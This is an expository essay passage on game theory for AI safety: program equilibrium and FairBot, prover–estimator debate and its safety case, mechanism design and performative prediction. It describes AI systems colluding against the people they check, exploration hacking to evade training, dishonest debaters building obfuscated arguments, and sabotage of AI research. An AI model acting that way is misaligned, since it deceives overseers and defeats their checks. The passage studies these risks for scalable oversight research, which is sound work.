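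Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Even with 50 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of prices to search. They compare logical induction to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is uncomputable but has still helped people think about practical methods. A logical inductor may never become certain of a general law of arithmetic, even if every example of it is confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method with coherent limiting probabilities can always avoid this.

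### Program equilibrium

Two players can also deliberately create circularity by letting their programs read each other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. A program often called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

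Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows that the same method supports a wide range of outcomes. Consider any payoffs that the players in a two-player game could get by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. Some program equilibrium produces those payoffs if each player gets at least the minimum that the other could hold them to. The programs check that their code matches, play the agreed strategies if it does, and punish the other player if it doesn't.

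In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs could have player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate only a third of the time. Player 1 then gets 0 on average and player 2 gets about 2.67. Player 1 can't do better by submitting another program, because player 2's program would then defect. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but the theorem doesn't help predict what the players will do.

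CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

### FairBot against itself

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what they can prove about each other's behaviour. One of these programs, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers.

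If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. FairBot's behavior against itself is less clear. Both copies might cooperate because each can prove that the other will, or both might defect because neither can prove this, and either outcome seems consistent.

In fact, they cooperate. Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □C mean that PA has a proof of C. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □C → C. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that whenever PA proves □C → C, it also proves C. The proof has four steps:

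1. Construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to □L → C, or "if L is provable, then C".
2. If L has a proof, so does □L → C. PA can also verify the proof of L, which gives a proof of □L. Together these give a proof of C. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves □L → □C.
3. Combining this with □C → C gives □L → C.
4. But □L → C is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. It can therefore prove □L, and by step 3 it proves C.

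So a proof of C exists, and FairBot finds it. The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. If A and B are the statements that the first and second FairBots cooperate, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and Löb's theorem gives A and B.

### Why each match has one outcome

FairBot is a modal agent, which means its action depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable. Barasz and colleagues use a theorem of provability logic to show that any match between two modal agents has exactly one outcome. The theorem is that if a sentence p is equivalent to a formula in which p appears only inside the provability operator □, then any other sentence satisfying the same equivalence is provably equivalent to p.

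One can find the outcome in stages. At stage 0, every statement counts as provable. At each later stage, a statement counts as provable if it was true at all earlier stages. The agents' actions eventually stop changing, and their final actions are the outcome.

| Match | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot against a program that always defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
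| PrudentBot against a program that always cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| A program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects, against itself | Defects | Defects | Defects |

The entries show the action of the program named first. Each stage depends only on earlier ones, so only one result is possible. This is the main difference from a program that returns a reflective oracle's prediction of its own output, for which 0, 1/2 and 1 are all consistent. The procedure is also quick, because each □ statement can switch from true to false only once, so there can't be more changes than □ statements.

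A unique outcome can still be bad. Two copies of the program in the last row both defect, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot because it cooperates when it finds no proof. They defect because Löb's theorem now makes defection provable.

The theorem also takes the programs as given. Two FairBots are in equilibrium, and so are two programs that always defect. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally. It does this by also requiring a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. But no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can always reward or punish some arbitrary feature of the program's behaviour. In games with several good outcomes, similar programs would still have to coordinate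 on one.

### Programs with limited time

FairBot can't run on a real computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's 2016 paper solves this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If two copies of FairBot consider only proofs of up to k symbols, they still cooperate once k is large enough.

In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell studied many such programs and listed matches whose outcomes they couldn't determine. They called the limited FairBot DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

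In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a particular proof system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so they must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results by computer, using about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI models.

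The outcomes of some matches are still unknown. Suppose DupocBot's opponent cooperates only because its own search for a proof fails. DupocBot then needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. The match has a definite outcome, but running the programs to find it would be infeasible because there are about 10¹³⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 20.

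Simulation can be much faster. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. With ε = 1%, a match between two copies ends after about 100 nested runs on average, and both cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs.

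### Which programs would people submit?

Duclaux and colleagues examined a prisoner's dilemma in which players choose from eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. They found three separate groups of equilibria. In one, both players always cooperate and each gets a payoff of 2. In another, both always defect and get 0. The third is a single equilibrium in which players choose among three programs at random and get 1.5 each on average.

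To see which equilibrium might occur, they simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population ended up cooperating, except in the simulations with a library of ten programs, where 97.5% did. The existence proof can't provide this evidence about equilibrium selection, but the evidence depends on which programs are available and how populations are assumed to change.

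Whether cooperation is good depends on who is cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to model two AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, where mutual cooperation means collusion. In their experiments, cooperation generally increased as programs learned more about each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that agents that can read each other's code might collude against the people they work for in ways people couldn't detect.

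The table compares the results on all four questions.

| Result | Unique? | Procedure? | Speed? | Guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic truth | No | None is possible | Doesn't apply | Probabilities are coherent and describe themselves to within any margin |
| Logical induction | No | Yes, by brute-force search | No computable bound on how long accuracy takes | Every logical inductor is accurate in the long run |
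| Program equilibrium | No, by the folk theorem | Yes, by comparing code | Fast | Each player gets at least the minimum the other could hold them to |
| Modal agents | Yes for a given pair of programs, no for the choice of programs | Yes, in stages | Few stages for simple programs | Depends on the program; nobody can exploit FairBot |
| Modal agents with limited proofs | Same as for modal agents | Yes, but searching all proofs is impractical | The search is finite but may be astronomically long | Two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough |

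## Does a theorem about honest equilibria show that debate training produces honesty?

AI debate is a training method that sets two AI systems against each other, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A recent theorem shows that, under certain conditions, nearly all answers are correct in every equilibrium of one debate game. This is more informative than an existence theorem, but it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

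### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for tasks too hard for people to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, the second disputes one step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library is installed. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code, and the verdict determines both systems' rewards.

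The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power can settle extremely hard problems by judging a debate, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may be unable to find an error even when they know there is one.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in debates between people about physics, a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains an error that neither side can locate. For example, suppose x is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that x isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The opponent has to pick one to challenge, and the dishonest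 debater then splits that range into ten again. After d rounds, the probability that the opponent has picked the false claim every time is only 1 in 10ᵈ.

The judge can't just reject such arguments, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument, but this loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

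### How prover–estimator debate works

In prover–estimator debate, one system, the prover, answers a question and supports the answer with subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. It doesn't have to find the error, as the opponent did in earlier forms of debate.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a first reward, which on average is proportional to the probability that the estimator gave to the prover's answer.
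2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the current claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
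4. The prover picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the current claim is true. The prover gains or loses the gap between the verdict and the estimator's probability, again depending on whether it predicted the direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each round, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

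Suppose a drug works if at least two of three trials are sound, and all three are sound. Two trials would have to fail to overturn the conclusion, so if each trial fails with probability δ, the conclusion is overturned with probability at most 1.5δ, which makes ρ = 1.5. With one round of subclaims, the stakes are 4/9 for the first reward, 2/3 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's verdict.

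An honest estimator gives probability 1 throughout, and the prover earns 4/9, or about 0.44. If the estimator instead starts at 40%, the first reward falls to 0.18, but the prover says that 40% is too low and gains more later:

- If the estimator now tells the truth about the trials, the implied probability jumps from 40% to 100%, and the prover gains 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4.
- If the estimator stays consistent, it must claim a 60% chance that at least two trials fail. It can do this by giving each trial a 40% chance of failing, but no less on average. The judge finds that the chosen trial is sound, and the prover gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

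Either way, the prover ends up with 0.58, so the estimator would have done better to be honest.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that x is prime and uses the ten ranges. The estimator runs a fast test and gives this claim a probability of 0, so the prover's first reward is 0. It then estimates that exactly one range contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each range, which is consistent with its first answer. Suppose the debate ends there and the judge learns the truth about the range that the prover picks. If the prover says that the estimator underrates the claim "no factor here", it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, which averages zero. It could have earned the first reward by admitting that x isn't prime.

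### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other (the estimator) responds to it. A strategy covers a debater's behaviour on all questions, so in training it corresponds to a whole model. In an α-approximate equilibrium, the estimator can't gain more than α by responding differently, and the prover can't gain more than α by committing to a different strategy, given how the estimator would respond to it.

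Let d be the number of rounds of subclaims and ε a small error tolerance. The theorem assumes that α is below ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. It also makes two assumptions about the questions, each of which may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them:

- Some available prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim in its argument.
- The argument's sensitivity to errors is at most ρ.

The estimator may also use more computing power than the prover, up to a stated bound. Then, in every α-approximate equilibrium, the prover correctly answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions.

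Like the first welfare theorem, this claim is about every equilibrium, so it holds whichever one occurs. Proving that an equilibrium exists is easy because the game has finitely many strategies. One could in principle work out the estimator's best response to each prover and pick the prover that does best.

However, the conditions are strict. With ε set to 1%, the guarantee is that the prover is right on more than 95% of questions. For ρ = 1.5 and five rounds, this requires α to be below about 0.0009, on a scale where the judge's verdict is worth up to 1. For ρ = 4 and ten rounds, α must be below about 2.4 billionths, and each assumption about the questions can fail on only about two in a billion questions. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the errors could all fall on one important kind.

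The proof relies on another existence result, which says that for every prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. To construct it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with equal probabilities and correct them whenever some test that uses the prover's abilities can tell them from the true answers. They show that this stops after a limited number of corrections, so the resulting program isn't too large. But each correction requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute, so nobody could run the procedure, and training would have to find a good estimator in some other way. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, suggests that exponential time is probably unavoidable without further assumptions, and lists this as an open problem.

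The estimator's computing power is only loosely "comparable" to the prover's. The upper bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of (ρᵈ⁺¹/ε)², which is about 1.3 million in the first example and almost 2 × 10¹⁷ in the second, though a much smaller estimator might be enough.

### Argument stability is not dynamic stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4.

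An argument's stability is unrelated to whether training converges. The drug argument has the same ρ before anyone trains a debater. Two debaters could use only very stable arguments and still circle an equilibrium, as players using gradient updates do in matching pennies.

Argument stability protects honest provers, because the estimator can profit from lying when an argument is unstable. Suppose the drug works only if all three trials are sound, but the stakes still assume ρ = 1.5. The estimator can start with a 40% chance that the drug works and then, without contradicting itself, give each trial a 20% chance of failing, with at most one failing. The judge's verdict then earns the prover only 0.2, and the prover's total is 0.38, less than the 0.44 it would earn against an honest estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this weakness makes the protocol less useful but not less safe,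 because the protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper, dated July 2026, uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The first version also built stable arguments from independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, argues that correlated evidence could undermine that method. The new definition covers any pattern of correlation between errors, so ρ = 1.5 holds for the three trials however their errors are related.

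Beth Barnes, who helped discover obfuscated arguments, assessed the first version in comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Barnes was "really impressed" by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability requirement excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

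Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute, asked why the result didn't warrant a larger change in view, since it shows that obfuscation need not let a dishonest prover win. Barnes replied that one could always prevent such wins by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones, and the protocol doesn't do this for the original examples. Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment and hoped for more experiments with people and for data sets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments.

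The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ, but Barnes's objection still applies. If each claim depends on all 100 of its subclaims, ρ is 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ over d rounds, so debate takes no less work than checking all 100ᵈ final claims.

### The safety case and its first claim

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where such a theorem would fit into an argument that a real system is safe. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Their safety case makes four claims:

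1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because debate training continues.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The theorem supports part of the second claim, but it assumes the first. Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three steps.

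| Step | Proposed evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can be in equilibrium | A proof | A way to find them |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement, and outputs look reasonable | Evidence that no very different strategy would do better |
| The local equilibrium is approximately global | Fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table, and guarantees that the models explored well | Results for neural networks, and a method for getting the guarantees |

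They worry most about the last step, because of what they call exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, an estimator might never use an effective reply to a certain kind of false claim. Training would then appear to have converged, although a better reply existed.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests, one of which is to keep training the estimator while holding the prover fixed and see whether the prover's reward falls. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the prover's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded. But a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a weak estimator, so such a test is needed even when the prover is doing well. The test has a similar weakness, because the extra training might also fail to find the estimator's better reply to the prover.

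Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap. They think exploration hacking is the main way to miss the global equilibrium, but they call this view "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

The second claim also needs evidence that the theorem can't provide. Buhl and colleagues must show that a complete debate, covering every possible argument, would reach true conclusions, and that human judges don't make systematic errors. Charlie Steiner raised the problem of systematic errors in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary. If judges consistently misjudge some kind of claim, the prover can steer the debate towards claims of that kind, and the estimator must contradict either the judge or itself. Irving agreed that this was "a big issue". Buhl and colleagues also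 have no evidence yet that most relevant arguments are stable.

The argument for the fourth claim assumes that every mistake is as harmful as possible. If an agent takes 1,000 actions before its next update and 1% are bad, we should expect ten bad actions, so the argument works only if serious sabotage requires many more than ten. Correct answers may also not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can still reveal information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

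### What happened when researchers tried it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters using a version of prover–estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover defended an answer by breaking it into subclaims, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 during training, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. The larger models did little better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 50%.

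This is weak evidence about debate between capable models. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant subclaims doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment can't show whether equilibria are honest when those conditions hold. Guan and Hou also updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or 20 times in a run of 100, and penalised it for moving away from the original model, so it isn't surprising that the prover barely changed. The game also differed from the one in the theorem, because they trained the estimator to match the judge's labels rather than to minimise the prover's reward.

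Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute prover–estimator debate. The limitations they list are small models, short debates, noisy verdicts and the lack of a test for obfuscated arguments. But they describe the failures as structural and not merely a matter of scale, which is hard to justify from three small models. The experiment shows that setting up the rewards isn't enough for learning to start, so developers need to check that it has started before they rely on the first claim of the safety case.

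Other debate experiments have had more success, but mostly in an easier setting. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most positive results come from tests where the debaters can see reference material that the judge can't. Buhl and colleagues add that the benefit hasn't so far carried over to tests where the judge's main disadvantage is skill rather than information. These experiments also used simpler protocols, so they provide little evidence about whether training reaches the equilibria in the theorem.

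### A stronger equilibrium, and the problem of learning it

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy, one that no other beats whatever the opponent does. The first debater breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second checks the argument's sensitivity, ρ, and wins immediately if it is above a fixed limit. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debaters repeat the process.

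Suppose the first debater says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, when at most half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supportive are not, so the second debater can pick one of them at random and find a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time, without knowing in advance which ones are false. If the first debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, so the first debater loses because its argument is too sensitive to errors.

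The guarantee applies to each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also say that training for dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable than training for Stackelberg equilibria, though they report no training experiments. When the structure of the argument is explicit, the second debater's part is simple enough that developers might not need to train it. Only the first debater would then have to learn, which removes the risk that the two keep adapting to each other without converging.

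The training signal could still be weak. An honest first debater always wins, but the theorem only guarantees that a first debater who starts with a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. This minimum is 13% with ρ = 1.5 and five rounds, but about one in a million with ρ = 4 and ten rounds. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that can only ask the human judge for verdicts can do substantially better for such arguments.

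Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory has mostly ignored learning. The debater with the right answer may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists. In one of their examples, the debate is about a single yes-or-no question, and the first debater can choose between two arguments. The judge always reaches the correct answer if the first debater uses the right argument, and otherwise follows the second debater's reply. The first debater starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only after losing.

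The first debater has a 1/4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the wrong argument. If it does, and the second debater always replies in its favour, it wins every round and never learns. A second debater who always argues for the opposite answer would prevent this. But the usual objective rates second debaters by how often they could lose in the worst case, and by that measure they are all equally good, because any of them would lose every round to an opponent who already knew the right answer and argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that a debater could have avoided.

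Even this doesn't always work. In another example, debaters who minimise their avoidable losses can get half of all answers wrong, whereas debaters who cooperate to learn the truth make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues constructed these examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't infer from them how common such failures would be in practice.

They also find that learning from debate can be very sensitive to the judge's errors. For any number m, there are tasks on which cooperating debaters make at most m mistakes if the judge is perfect, but a number proportional to m × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts.

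## When can a designer guarantee a single equilibrium that is reached?

Someone who sets up a debate, a forecasting system or a training game can choose its rules, whereas economists had to take markets as they found them. Goeree and Lindsay chose the rules when they stabilised Scarf's economy with a schedule market. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, asks for mechanisms "to direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria". Theorists know several ways to get a single equilibrium that players reach, but all of them have drawbacks.

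### Good equilibria, and only good equilibria

A mechanism designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that produce it. Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), gives the example of an energy authority that must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second. Their rankings depend on how much they care about the future, which they know and the authority doesn't.

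| | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking | Desired fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: they care mostly about the present | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2: they care a lot about the future | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

If the authority asks Alice and Bob which state they are in and tosses a coin when they disagree, the outcome will always depend on the coin toss. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2, and Bob prefers oil in both, so he always reports state 1.

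Maskin's solution is to let Alice choose a row and Bob a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice's best reply is Top, which gives oil. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply is Right, which gives gas. Each state has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it produces the desired fuel.

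A mechanism partially implements a goal if at least one equilibrium produces a desired outcome, and fully implements it if an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium does so. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, shows the difference. No bid ever does better than an honest one. If a painting is worth £10 to Ann and £6 to Ben, honest bids give it to Ann for £6. But Ben bidding £20 and Ann bidding nothing is also an equilibrium, because Ben gets the painting free and Ann could win only by paying £20. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) points out that a rule can make honesty a dominant strategy and still have dishonest equilibria with different outcomes.

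A proof that an honest equilibrium exists establishes only partial implementation. The theorem about prover–estimator debate is closer to full implementation because it covers every approximate equilibrium.

### What incentives can't do

Maskin proved in 1977 that a mechanism can fully implement a goal in Nash equilibrium only if the goal is monotonic. A goal is monotonic if an outcome that is desirable in one state is also desirable in every other state where it hasn't fallen relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking.

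Suppose Alice ranks the fuels gas, oil, coal, nuclear in state 1 and gas, oil, nuclear, coal in state 2, while Bob ranks them nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Any mechanism that works must have an equilibrium in state 1 that produces oil. The same strategies are an equilibrium in state 2, because Bob's preferences haven't changed and gas is still the only fuel Alice prefers to oil. If she could get gas by switching strategy, these strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium in state 1. Oil is therefore also an equilibrium outcome in state 2, where the authority doesn't want it.

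The same argument applies to two AI systems that report on whether some code is safe. If neither system's ranking of the possible verdicts depends on whether the code is safe, no mechanism based only on their reports can produce the right verdict in every equilibrium. A developer can change what the systems are rewarded for, which the energy authority can't do with Alice and Bob. But the rewards must depend on something that differs between safe and unsafe code, such as a judge's verdict on a subclaim.

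Monotonicity is nearly sufficient if there are at least three players. Maskin's other condition, "no veto power", requires an outcome to count as desirable if everyone, or everyone but one player, ranks it first. The two-player case is harder because, when the players' behaviour doesn't fit together, it may be impossible to tell which of them deviated. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) cites a proof that no mechanism can implement a bargaining solution in Nash equilibrium if the solution is Pareto optimal and treats both sides alike.

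### What implementation asks of the players

These results assume that the players know each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium. Many of the proofs also rely on "integer games", in which whoever names the largest whole number chooses the outcome if the players' reports conflict in certain ways. There is no largest number, so players who disagree about the outcome have no best reply, and the bad equilibrium disappears. The proof doesn't show what real players would do in such a game.

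Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, construct a finite mechanism that doesn't need integer games. Players report the state and their own preferences, and a player's report is challenged if it contradicts the preferences another player reports. The fine for being challenged is larger than any gain from lying.

Their guarantee covers every correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching even after learning their own part of the draw. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the guarantee is stronger than Maskin's. It also applies to players who learn by regret matching, a no-regret algorithm under which the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Since all of these equilibria produce the desired outcome, the share of rounds with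 any other outcome must shrink to zero. In simulations of a buyer and a seller, players who knew nothing about each other's preferences converged to the desired outcomes.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a designer can guarantee a single equilibrium that is reached if and only if monotonicity holds, even with two players. However, the designer must be able to impose large fines and use lotteries, and players who reach the equilibrium by learning must face the same situation many times.

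Designers can implement some goals that aren't monotonic by having players move in sequence, but *Price & Choose* (2022) cites a proof that bad equilibria can return under such mechanisms if players are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. The designer must also know what the players can do. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda mentions a theorem about how to write contracts for an agent whose possible actions are unknown, but the theorem assumes that the agent can't do severe harm, for example through sabotage.

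### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast that people act on also has to be in equilibrium with its effects. Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability p of a bank run, and worried customers then make the actual probability 0.1 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the newspaper starts at 0.8 and then always publishes the probability its last forecast produced, it will publish 0.5, 0.35, 0.275 and so on, each half as far from 0.2 as the one before.

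This works because the response is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different forecasts closer together by at least some fixed proportion. A contraction can't have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer while leaving both where they are. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that, on a space such as the interval from 0 to 1, a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that applying it repeatedly leads there from any starting point. His theorem also shows how quickly this happens, whereas Brouwer's shows only that a fixed point exists. But Banach's theorem requires a contraction, which is a much stronger assumption than continuity.

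A steeper response can have several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank run whose probability, given a forecast of p, is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. The slope of f at 0.6 is 1.225, so small errors grow there. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast, any starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1 and any above it leads to 0.9.

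### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study machine-learning models whose predictions affect the data they will later learn from. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back. Whether retraining leads to such a model depends on three numbers:

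- ε measures how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures how strongly the loss, the error that training minimises, curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
- β measures how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. So if ε < γ/β, retraining is a contraction and converges to a unique stable model. For a forecast p of an outcome y, which is 1 if there is a bank run and 0 otherwise, the squared error (y − p)² has β = γ = 2. If the actual probability of a run is 0.1 + 0.5p, then ε = 0.5, so each round at least halves the distance, as happened with the newspaper's forecasts.

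Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. In one example, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ, which doesn't curve. The only stable value is 0. But if θ starts out positive, retraining sets it to −1, then to 1, and keeps alternating forever, however small ε is. Their existence theorem still guarantees a stable value here, since it requires only a continuous, convex loss, a compact set of parameters and data that don't shift too abruptly.

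A neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in its weights, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply directly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist, or may be PPAD-hard to find, without strong convexity or when predictions influence people too strongly. It shows that a random mixture of models can still be approximately stable, however people respond.

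The text a language model generates can end up in its next training set. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) cites a proof that retraining converges if the amount of generated text is small enough. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. A model that always produced the same sentence would be stable if it learned only from its own output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists several studies in which repeated training on generated text made models degenerate.

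### Rewarding accuracy can reward the wrong forecast

Retraining treats the current data as given. A designer could instead reward a forecaster for accuracy and let it account for its own influence. Economists and statisticians reward accuracy with proper scoring rules, such as squared error. Under these rules, honest forecasts earn the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

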